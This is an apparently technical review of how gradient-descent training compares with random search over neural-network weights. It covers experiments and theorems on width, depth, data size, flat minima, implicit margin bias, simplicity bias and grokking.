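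In tests of widths from 30 to 1,000, the high-entropy networks had a larger advantage when they were narrow. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. These tests compared the high-entropy networks with networks trained by Adam instead of SGD. The advantage could have shrunk because typical solutions got worse or because the optimiser got better. The second explanation is plausible because SGD improved with width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, while random search hardly changed.

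The size of the advantage also depends on the task. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the same research group, studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict well only after much more training. The high-entropy advantage was more pronounced there than in the group's earlier work, and typical solutions are much better on such tasks than the ones gradient descent finds first. The paper compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass, in a poor arrangement that it leaves only slowly. An experimental optimiser that the researchers built from Wang-Landau molecular dynamics removed the delay.

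### From 30 to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues noticed that random search had done worse than SGD in experiments with very little data, while typical solutions had done well in experiments with much more. They therefore measured the difference at intermediate amounts of data, with 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and tested on 10,000 further images.

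Every weight in their networks is either −1 or +1, so $g(A,Q)$ is a count. The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. It has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible settings. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer with 324 weights, and a wider version doubles the hidden layer to 128 units.

To make the calculation feasible, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a range of ten percentage points around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, occasionally swapping networks between neighbouring walks. Each step flipped three to nine weights, and the computer then checked the new network on all the training and test images. The longest calculation ran for nearly a billion steps per walk and took 645 hours, or almost four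 weeks.

At perfect training accuracy, the count falls so steeply on either side of its peak that random search would almost always land very close to the peak. The researchers therefore used the test accuracy at the peak as the result of random search.

Gradient descent can't adjust weights in small steps when they can only be −1 or +1, so the researchers used BinaryConnect for the comparison. It stores a continuous value for each weight, adjusts that value during training and uses only its sign to compute the network's outputs. They ran it with Adam, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step. The table shows the test accuracy of the base network.

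| Images | Training set size | Random search | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD (small batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Two sets of images, three networks and two ways of training give 12 comparisons for each number of images. Gradient training led random search by an average of 25.0 percentage points with 30 images, 11.9 with 300 and 9.6 with 600. The lead shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 images.

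When the number of images rose from 300 to 600, four of gradient descent's 12 leads over random search grew, three of them by about one point or less. The fourth, for the deeper network trained on digits with full batches, rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The reported spread of gradient descent's accuracy in that case was 5.8 points with 300 images and 4.3 with 600, so all four increases could be noise. But most of the narrowing had happened by 300 images, and the experiment can't show whether the lead eventually disappears. With 600 images, the leads still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points, and in the base network random search made more than twice as many errors on digits as full-batch gradient descent.

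A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink as both procedures approach 100% accuracy, whether or not they find the same functions. But in Mingard and colleagues' comparison of Adagrad with the Gaussian process, the two procedures did produce more of the same labellings as the data increased.

Gradient training's lead over random search did not come from the randomness of small batches. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no such randomness, was more accurate on average than the small-batch version in 16 of the 18 combinations of images, network and training set size.

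Doubling the width of the hidden layer improved random search in five of six cases, usually by about two points. Gradient descent also improved with width, so its lead over random search did not consistently shrink or grow. Adding a layer improved random search in three cases and made it worse in the other three. Gradient descent's lead was often smaller in the deeper network, mainly because the extra layer reduced its accuracy in every case.

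Pakman and colleagues say they designed the experiment to isolate an effect of geometry, and that it does not model large-scale training. Networks with two-valued weights may have a different bias from ordinary ones, and BinaryConnect differs from ordinary gradient descent. The comparison also varies the amount of data by only a factor of 20.

### Why more data helps random search

A simple calculation shows why random search can improve so abruptly. Suppose there are two groups of functions. Random weights compute a function from the "rough" group with probability 10^-5, and these functions get 30% of inputs wrong. They compute a function from the "accurate" group with probability 10^-20, and these get 5% wrong. (The numbers are made up.) On average, each training example leaves 70% of the rough group's volume and 95% of the accurate group's, so after $m$ examples the ratio of accurate to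 rough is about

$$\frac{10^{-20}\times 0.95^m}{10^{-5}\times 0.70^m} = 10^{-15}\times 1.357^m .$$

With 30 examples, the ratio is about 10^-11, so random search practically always returns a rough function. The two groups are equally likely at about 113 examples. With 300, the ratio is about 10^25, and random search practically always returns an accurate function. An optimiser with its own preference for the accurate group would do much better than random search with 30 examples, but no better with 300.

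Real networks compute functions with a range of error rates, so the change is more gradual. The calculation also suggests why solutions become more alike. Each new example removes more of the volume from functions with high error rates, which vary most in how badly they predict. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak in their counts became sharper with more data for every network and both image datasets.

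In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan and two colleagues measured this effect around individual trained networks. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in a random direction until the training loss rose above 0.1, and recorded the distance $r$. They repeated this for 500 directions. In a network with $n$ parameters, the volume of the region around the solution is then roughly

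$$V \approx V_{ball}\times \text{average of } r^n ,$$

where $V_{ball}$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball with radius 1.

Researchers trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the volume of the low-loss region around each one, using the loss on the same small training set for all of them. Networks trained on more images also fitted the small set, but their regions were much smaller. For example, a fully connected network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits got 97.7% of the test digits right, while one trained on just 60 got 67.5% right but had the larger region, as measured by the loss on those 60 images.

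Adding images almost always shrank every region. The regions around solutions from small training sets shrank fastest, and usually vanished, because those networks got the new images wrong. The solutions from larger training sets then had the largest regions among those the researchers compared. For the image tasks, the longest distance $r_{max}$ followed a power law in the number of training images $D$,

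$$r_{max} \propto D^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = -0.18$ for the fully connected network on MNIST and −0.34 for a similar network on CIFAR-10. With $\alpha = -0.18$, ten times as much data reduces the distance by about a third. That small change in distance is a huge change in volume. For 10,000 parameters, it would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10^1800.

Networks with small regions can also predict badly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting networks predicted badly and had even smaller regions. Adding about 3% as many wrongly labelled images as there were original images was enough to make a noticeable difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that small training sets allow many small regions of bad solutions and a few small regions of very good ones, and that training usually finds neither.

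These volumes are rough estimates. In high dimensions, the average of $r^n$ depends almost entirely on the longest distance. With 10,000 parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10^43 times as much. The method also includes only weights that can be reached in a straight line from the solution without crossing the loss limit. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences on image tasks are large enough to hold despite such errors. Using only 50 directions gave a similar ordering of the volumes.

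The pattern did not hold on two other tasks, arithmetic with remainders and a toy problem with points on a rolled-up surface. On these tasks, once the training set was large enough, training found solutions with smaller regions than those it found with even more data. This may still be compatible with the random-search account, because random search depends on the total volume of all solutions of a kind, and many small regions can have more total volume than one large region.

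The same distinction matters for grokking. Fan and colleagues extended training on the arithmetic task from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the region around the network shrank. The other research group found that, on grokking tasks, networks that predict well have higher entropy. If both results are right, there must be many small regions of good solutions, or good regions whose shape the straight-line method misses. The two studies used different networks and measures, so they may not conflict at all.

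### When width makes random search fail

Theorems can sometimes settle what happens at unlimited width or depth, which experiments can't. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Yotam Alexander and colleagues studied a simplified network whose task is to reconstruct a hidden low-rank matrix, $W^*$. A matrix is a table of numbers. It has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and low rank if it is the sum of a few rank-one matrices.

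Each training example is a weighted sum of the hidden matrix's entries, together with the weights used in the sum. There are fewer examples than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit. The model builds its answer from $d$ layers,

$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1))),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed rule applied to every entry, such as tanh, or no change at all in a linear model. The width $k$ is the size of the matrices' shared inner dimension, and it is large enough for the model to produce a matrix of any rank. The test loss measures errors on weighted sums that the training examples leave completely undetermined.

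The theorem about width covers rules with $\sigma(-a) = -\sigma(a)$, which include tanh and the linear model but not ReLU. Random search draws all the weights until the training loss falls below a fixed threshold. As the width grows with the depth held fixed, the probability that random search achieves a low test loss approaches the probability that a single random draw achieves it:

$$P(\text{low test loss}\mid\text{low training loss}) - P(\text{low test loss}) \to 0 .$$

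In a very wide model, fitting the training data makes random search no better at predicting the rest of the data. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the difference that fitting makes shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the width.

We can see why in a linear model with two layers. Every entry of the matrix is a sum of $k$ products,

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} a_{il}\,b_{lj}.$$

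Suppose the first row of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1 and 2, and the second row starts with 3. If $k$ were 1, the matrix would have rank one, so the last entry would have to be 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. The theorem doesn't cover a model that narrow, because it can't produce every rank. With many terms in each sum, the entries behave like independent draws from the same bell curve. The three known entries then carry no information about the last one, and random search fills it in at random. The same is true of weighted sums of entries, since the sums in the test are at right angles to the ones in training.

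Gradient descent can succeed where random search fails. The paper cites an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about the two-layer linear model. If the training sums are suitably varied and gradient descent starts from very small weights, the probability that it reaches a low test loss approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case of random search doing worse than gradient descent.

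They also ran random search and gradient descent on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 training sums and up to 100 million random draws per trial. As the model got wider, random search got worse until it was no better than an untrained model. Gradient descent did well at all widths, though less well with a variant of ReLU that the theorem does not cover.

### When depth makes random search succeed

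Depth has the opposite effect in this model. The theorem about depth assumes a linear model and a hidden matrix of rank one and size one. It also assumes that the random weights follow a bell curve and are rescaled so that their product has size one. With the width fixed, the probability that random search fits the training data but predicts badly shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows.

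This happens because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other. Suppose each extra layer multiplies the ratio of the largest stretch to the second-largest by 1.5 on average. The ratio is about 58 after ten layers and more than 600 million after 50. The product is therefore almost exactly rank one before any training.

The training sums then only have to identify the right rank-one matrix. The theorem requires that they roughly preserve the size of any matrix with rank up to two. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so if both give nearly the same training sums, they must be nearly equal. In experiments with up to ten layers, random search got closer to gradient descent as depth increased, even without the rescaling.

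Depth helps here because deep models are biased toward low-rank matrices, and the hidden matrix has low rank. The same bias could do harm if the hidden matrix had a higher rank. In one experiment with a hidden matrix of rank two, gradient descent itself got worse in the deepest models, where it fit the data with matrices whose effective rank was too low.

This may help explain why experiments on depth disagree. Depth helped typical solutions on the spiral problem, had mixed effects in the networks with two-valued weights, and hurt random search in Peleg and Hein's image networks, where extra layers seemed to make random functions more complex, unlike in the linear model. Depth changes which functions the architecture makes more likely, and how that affects prediction depends on the task.

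### Can the results about width be reconciled?

Random search provably fails at matrix reconstruction when the model is wide. But the infinitely wide model used as a stand-in for random search closely matched SGD on 10,000 digits. At least four differences between the two settings could explain why the outcomes differ so much.

The most important factor is probably how similar the inputs are. Alexander and colleagues show that each column of the matrix $W$ is the output of an ordinary fully connected network for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No two of these inputs have the 1 in the same position, and in an infinitely wide network with the kinds of units that the theorem covers, their outputs are uncorrelated. The right answer for one input then doesn't help with another, unlike with the correlated images A and B in the earlier example.

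Digits are different because two images of a 7 share many bright pixels, so an infinitely wide network gives them correlated outputs and can predict one output from the other. It loses the link between different outputs that share hidden units. Telling even digits from odd ones takes only one output, so it doesn't need that link, but matrix reconstruction does because low rank is a relation between the rows and columns.

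The digit network also used ReLU units, which the theorem about width excludes. ReLU units never produce negative values, so even inputs with nothing in common get somewhat correlated outputs.

The starting weights also differ. SGD on the digits started from random weights of ordinary size, whereas gradient descent in the matrix model started close to zero. Random search in the matrix model still drew weights of ordinary size. The guarantee for gradient descent requires a starting variance that shrinks faster than $k^{-13}$ as the width $k$ grows, but the theorem about random search keeps the variance fixed, so the two results don't compare the procedures with the same distribution of weights.

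The size of the initial weights could matter a great deal. Under a bell curve with variance $v$, the probability density of a weight setting is proportional to $e^{-s/2v}$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared weights. If two settings both fit the data, one with $s = 2$ and the other with $s = 3$, the first is 1.6 times as probable when $v = 1$, but about 5 × 10^21 times as probable when $v = 0.01$. Random search from very small weights would therefore almost always return a solution with nearly the smallest weights that fit the data. In a linear model with two layers, such solutions tend to produce matrices of low rank. This search might predict much better than the random search in the theorem, though it would take an enormous number of draws. Some of gradient descent's advantage in the matrix model may therefore come from starting with small weights.

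More images of digits help random search because each image carries information about similar ones. In the infinitely wide matrix model, another training sum gives no information about the sums that are still undetermined, so more data doesn't make random search better at predicting them. More data can therefore shrink gradient descent's lead on images but leave it in place in matrix reconstruction.

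These differences reconcile the theorem with the digit experiment, but they don't explain all the experiments on finite networks. As a network gets wider, its prior over functions approaches that of a fixed Gaussian process, so the accuracy of random search should eventually level off. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width hardly affected random search. It is less clear why doubling the hidden layer from 64 to 128 units usually improved random search in the networks with two-valued weights. Those networks may still have been too narrow for the accuracy to level off, or two-valued weights may behave differently.

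We also don't know whether the close match on 10,000 digits would hold for random search in the actual network, which has 1,024 units per layer. Peleg and Hein sampled finite networks using at most a few dozen images, and Pakman and colleagues stopped at 600. Yang and colleagues used more data but selected networks by their loss. None of these experiments compares SGD with random search in the same finite network, at zero training errors, on thousands of images.

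## What does gradient descent add of its own?

Researchers also study optimiser bias by working out mathematically which solutions gradient descent can reach. They have found several mechanisms this way, most of them proved only for simple models. A mechanism makes gradient descent differ from random search only if random search doesn't favour the same solutions, and some of these mechanisms favour solutions that random search also favours to some extent.

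### Moving the boundary away from the examples

A linear classifier computes $w\cdot x$, the weighted sum of the numbers in the input $x$, and labels the input by the sign of the result. To simplify the notation, we reverse the sign of every input whose correct label is negative, so that a positive result is always correct. If some $w$ gets every training example right, the data are linearly separable, and a range of directions for $w$ usually works. The margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example.

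Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) approaches the direction with the largest margin from any starting point. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $\hat w\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every training example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most as fast as $\log\log t$, so $\hat w$ eventually determines the direction.

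The reason is easiest to see with the similar loss $e^{-w\cdot x}$. Each step multiplies every example $x_n$ by $e^{-w\cdot x_n}$ and the step size, then adds the results to the weights. If one example has a score $w\cdot x_n$ of 10 and another has a score of 20, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. Only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, so the weights become a weighted sum of those examples, which is the mathematical condition for the largest margin.

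The proof requires separable data, a small enough step and a loss that falls off exponentially. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and to more losses, but showed that it fails for losses that fall off too slowly. The result also depends on the optimiser, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam has a different bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the result, when it holds, can explain good predictions, because standard theorems guarantee them for classifiers with large margins.

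A small example shows how gradient descent differs from random search. Suppose two training inputs, both labeled positive, have equal length and lie at angles of 60° and −60° from the horizontal. The weights fit both if their direction is within 30° of the horizontal. Random search with bell-curve weights returns every direction in that range equally often, while gradient descent always approaches 0°. A new input at 80° gets a positive result from any direction in that range above −10°, so random search labels it positive two-thirds of the time and gradient descent does so every time, even if the correct label is negative.

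Gradient descent therefore picks a central solution from the range that random search samples. Its solution also depends on the lengths of the inputs. Doubling the length of the input at 60° moves the largest-margin direction about 11° towards the other input, but doesn't affect random search, which depends only on whether each answer is right.

This mechanism is very slow. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, $\log t$ only doubles, so the distance from the final direction roughly halves, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training at the first perfect score, so the mechanism had little time to take effect. Peleg and Hein trained for longer and found that SGD greatly improved networks that already fit the data. Margin growth may explain part of that improvement, but their networks weren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

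### Large steps rule out sharp solutions

The size of the steps also limits where training can end. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\lambda x^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum. The curvature $\lambda$ is large if the valley is narrow. The slope is $\lambda x$, so a step of size $\eta$ takes training from $x$ to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,x .$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gets closer to a minimum only if the curvature $\lambda$ there is below $2/\eta$, which is 200 for $\eta = 0.01$. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At 250, each step lands on the other side, one and a half times as far away, so gradient descent with this step size can't settle at such a sharp minimum even if it starts right beside it.

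Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what this means for the function a network computes. They studied networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared-error loss, whose functions are chains of straight lines. Suppose such a function $f$ fits the data and none of its kinks falls on a training point. SGD can settle there stably only if

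$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx \;\le\; \frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The left side adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, weighted by a function $g$ that is largest near the middle of the training data. The limit is 99.5 for $\eta=0.01$ and 9.5 for $\eta = 0.1$, so larger steps allow only smoother functions, wherever training starts. In one experiment, tripling the step size close to a minimum made the loss jump, and training eventually settled at a different, smoother function. The theorem puts no limit on the function beyond the outermost training points, because $g$ is zero there.

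Larger networks also reach this limit. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes what Cohen and colleagues called the edge of stability. Full-batch gradient descent steadily increases the curvature until the loss suddenly spikes. Training then recovers, and the loss continues to fall unevenly while the curvature stays close to the limit. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* (2026), Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found that these instabilities guide training towards flatter regions. They attribute this to the directions of greatest curvature rotating during an instability.

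It is less clear that flatness itself improves predictions. For example, a network that outputs $uvx$ might be trained to output 1 when the input is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature at a solution is $u^2+v^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (20, 1/20) compute the same function, but the curvature is 2 at the first pair and about 400 at the second. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle at the second pair, but it can still learn the same function by settling at the first. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* argues that flatness is informative only in combination with the size of the weights, because together they reflect the volume of the solutions.

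A preference for flat regions is therefore partly a preference for large volume, which random search has too. For a minimum with curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the volume of the surrounding low-loss region is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n}} .$$

If one solution has a quarter of another's curvature in each of 100 directions, its region is 2^100 (about 10^30) times as large.

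But the stability limit applies only to the largest curvature, while the volume depends on the curvature in every direction. Suppose solution A has a curvature of 300 in one direction and a curvature of 1 in the other 99, and solution B has a curvature of 100 in all 100 directions. With $\eta = 0.01$, gradient descent can settle at B but not at A, even though A's region is about 6 × 10^98 times as large. We can't tell from the stability results how often the two criteria conflict in real networks.

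### Finite steps act like a penalty

Step size matters even when training is stable. For the loss $\lambda x^2/2$ with $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.01$, a single step multiplies $x$ by 0.9. Infinitely small steps over the same time would multiply it by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.9048. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020, in a result that Geiping and colleagues review, that ordinary gradient descent on $L$ closely follows infinitely small steps on a slightly different loss:

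$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

In the example, the extra term increases the slope from $10x$ to $10.5x$. Infinitely small steps then multiply $x$ by $e^{-0.105}$, or 0.9003, which is much closer to 0.9.

This penalty is zero at every solution that fits the data exactly, since the gradient is zero there. It doesn't rank the finished solutions, but it can change which one training reaches. With a single training example and half the squared error as the loss, the squared gradient is

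$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 = r^2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the remaining error and $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Once the error is gone, $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ is also the curvature. The penalty therefore pushes training towards flatter solutions while there are still errors, and fades as they disappear.

For SGD, the penalty uses the average of the squared batch gradients instead of the squared gradient of the whole training set. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3, the full-batch penalty is zero, but the SGD penalty is $9\eta/4$. SGD therefore tends towards weights at which every batch has a small gradient.

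Geiping and colleagues call this bias a "2nd-order effect", referring to an actual expansion in powers of the step size. That expansion starts from idealised gradient descent rather than random search, so it doesn't measure how far SGD is from random search.

### Training without noise

If the main benefit of small batches comes from this penalty, adding the penalty directly should make the randomness unnecessary. Geiping and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs at every step. The table shows how accuracy on new photographs changed as they modified the training. Each full-batch row after the first includes the changes from the row above it.

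| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the initial 20-point gap came from poor optimisation. Once Geiping and colleagues trained for longer and limited the gradients, the full-batch network reached about the same training loss as SGD. It still misclassified 6.15% of new images. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate reduced this to 4.32%, a cut of about 30%. The improvement depended on the penalty, because doubling the learning rate without it made the network slightly worse.

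These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. To remove this randomness, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained only on those. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%. The same method also matched SGD in several other image networks.

So good predictions on this task don't require noisy gradients. But the experiment doesn't show that SGD's bias is unimportant, because the researchers replaced it with an explicit penalty. Adding simple random noise to full-batch training did not close the gap either, so small batches help for a more specific reason than randomness. Small batches are not always better, as Pakman and colleagues found in their networks with two-valued weights.

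With squared-error loss, SGD stops at any solution that fits every example exactly, because every batch has a gradient of zero there. Its noise, which could in principle make it more like random search, vanishes at that point, so SGD does not go on to explore other solutions.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, prevents this. *SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training uses small batches and weight decay, the weights generally never settle, because different batches keep pulling them in different directions.

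They also found that this combination quickly removes parts of the weights that don't affect the training outputs. A linear model with more weights than examples has such parts, and only weight decay changes them. If each step shrinks them by 0.1%, a pass through 1,000 examples one at a time shrinks them by 63%, while a full-batch pass, which is a single step, shrinks them by only 0.1%. Removing them can leave weight matrices with lower rank.

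Weight decay makes training depart from random search. In the earlier model with two weights, gradient descent matched random search exactly because training never changed the difference between the weights. Weight decay would gradually shrink that difference towards zero, removing most of the variety in the solutions.

### Starting from small weights

The size of the starting weights can determine whether training finds a sparse solution, one that uses only a few of the inputs. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied this in a model that multiplies each input by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. Two weights determine each coefficient,

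$$\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2,$$

and every weight starts at the same value $\alpha$.

Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with correct output 2. The coefficients (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both fit. Gradient descent from a large $\alpha$ ends close to (0.8, 0.4), which has the smallest sum of squares. From $\alpha=0.001$, it ends close to (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values.

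This happens because each $u_i$ grows at a rate proportional to its current value and to its input. Both therefore grow exponentially, but $u_1$ grows twice as fast as $u_2$. By the time $u_1$ has grown 1000-fold, from 0.001 to 1, $u_2$ has grown only about 32-fold, to 0.032, so the second coefficient, $u_2^2$, is just 0.001.

Pesme and colleagues proved that SGD makes the starting weights effectively even smaller. In a continuous-time model of SGD with a small enough step size $\gamma$, the solution is very probably the one that noise-free training would select from

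$$\alpha_{\infty,i}=\alpha\,\exp\!\left(-2\gamma\, c_i\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the average square of input $i$ and $L(t)$ is the loss at time $t$. Slower training gives a larger integral and a smaller effective start. In simulations with 100 inputs, 40 examples and only five relevant inputs, SGD and full-batch gradient descent both fit the data, but SGD's test loss was sometimes more than ten times lower.

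Starting from small weights does not always produce a sparse solution. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network* (Lyu and Zhu, 2023) showed that in linear networks with a single output, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, gradient descent from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The same optimiser can therefore be biased in opposite directions in two architectures that compute the same kind of function.

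Random search would have these preferences too if it drew equally small weights, because it would strongly favour the solutions that need the smallest weights, as in matrix reconstruction. In the diagonal network, a given set of coefficients needs a sum of squared weights of at least $\sum_i|\beta_i|$. This minimum is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4), so random search would favour the sparse solution. In a standard linear network, the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients also needs the smallest weights. In both models, gradient descent from a small start therefore favours the same solutions as random search with small weights, while random search with ordinary weights gives a different result.

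In classification with ReLU units, however, the scale of the weights hardly affects random search. Drawing smaller weights in random search would therefore not reproduce the improvement that Peleg and Hein found when they started SGD from smaller weights.

### Learning which inputs matter

The tangent-kernel theory of very wide networks assumes that training doesn't change how the network measures the similarity of two inputs. In networks of ordinary width, training can change this measure, which researchers call feature learning. The diagonal network gives a simple example. Its tangent kernel is

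$$\Theta(x,x')=4\sum_i (u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_i x'_i ,$$

so at the start every input counts equally. After training from $\alpha=0.001$ on the example above, the first input counts about 1,000 times as much as the second. After training from $\alpha = 10$, they still count almost equally, because the weights barely moved. Researchers call these cases the rich regime and the lazy (or kernel) regime.

Feature learning departs from the fixed-kernel theory, but random search can produce it too. A finite network that fits the data by chance also has hidden weights suited to those data. For example, if random search in the diagonal network returns coefficients close to (1, 0), the kernel of that network will usually emphasise the first input too. Conditioning on the data leaves the hidden features unchanged only in the infinitely wide limit.

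The experiment by Mingard and colleagues on 10,000 digits used a Gaussian process with fixed features as a stand-in for random search, so any remaining difference could come from the optimiser or from the finite width of the network.

### When simple features crowd out better ones

Feature learning can also concentrate on too few features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data in which two inputs each reveal the correct label. A single threshold on the first input separates the labels. The second input needs two thresholds, because it takes three values and the label alternates from one value to the next. After a few steps of gradient descent with large batches, the network predicts almost perfectly, but its weights on the second input have hardly changed from their random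 starting values.

The researchers found the same behaviour with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the two apart. To find out which part a network used, they replaced either the digits or the photographs with randomly chosen ones. Changing the photographs had no effect on accuracy, while changing the digits reduced it to chance. Yet one of the networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

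These networks do not have the largest possible margin. A classifier that combined many informative inputs could have a much larger margin, so small changes to the input would be less likely to make it misclassify. The theorem about linear classifiers therefore poorly predicts which features a nonlinear network will use.

Random search might also ignore the photographs. A network can fit every training example using either the digits or the photographs, so the data don't favour either, but an architecture biased towards simple functions could favour the digits without an optimiser. Shah and colleagues tested only trained networks, so their experiments don't separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's.

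Their next experiment is stronger evidence against SGD. They limited the simple input to at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex inputs still gave 100%. Fully connected networks trained with SGD relied only on the simple input and got about 95% of new examples right. The researchers had tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. When they removed the simple input, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones perfectly from the same number of examples.

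With enough data, random search would in principle avoid this mistake. A function with a 5% error rate gets 10,000 random training examples right with probability $0.95^{10{,}000}$, or about 10^-223. If random weights are much more likely than that to compute an accurate function, random search will almost certainly return one. Nobody has measured how likely random weights are to do this in these networks, so we can't say whether 10,000 examples would be enough. SGD, however, relied on the misleading simple feature even when there was enough data to learn the alternatives.

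### Cooling too fast

Grokking is another case in which gradient descent can do worse than random search. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when $x^2+y$ is divided by 67. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, took a long time to reach solutions that predicted well, even though these solutions had the largest volume at low training loss.

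The researchers argue that AdamW lowers the loss so quickly that it gets stuck among poor solutions, where the gradients are too small to move the weights much. Training could also get stuck if it had to pass through a region of very rare solutions to reach the good ones, but they found no such barrier, since the volume did not dip between the poor and good solutions. On a harder task that AdamW never learned, typical solutions also failed, so a large volume doesn't guarantee good predictions.

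Other researchers attribute the delay to the size of the weights. Holding the overall size (the square root of the sum of squared weights) at 30 removed most of the delay and brought AdamW much closer to the typical solutions. But WanD, the group's experimental optimiser, found good solutions while this size rose to about 175. Good predictions on this task therefore don't require small weights, though ordinary training may still rely on them. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near good solutions.

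*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) gives a similar thermodynamic account, in which noisy gradient descent eventually moves to good solutions because there are more of them. This resembles random search, but if training stops before that move, the result can be very different from what random search would return.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, measured how the weights move during the delay. The distance a layer's weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 to 0.01 over the first 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training, at 10,000 passes. The researchers also copied partly trained networks and added tiny random disturbances to the copies. Copies made after 100 or more passes stayed almost identical for a long time, which suggests that training had settled into a narrow path.

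The researchers then tried to move the networks off these paths. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they randomly exchanged about 1% of the weights within each layer, and rejected any exchange that raised the training loss above its initial value. The exchanges substantially shortened the delay before the network predicted well, even though they might be expected to destroy what it had learned. Large random noise had a similar effect, so the benefit seems to come from random exploration in general. These results are for a single-layer transformer on one arithmetic task.

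## Does the comparison carry over to large language models?

Given a sequence of tokens, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text. Later stages adapt the model to particular tasks.

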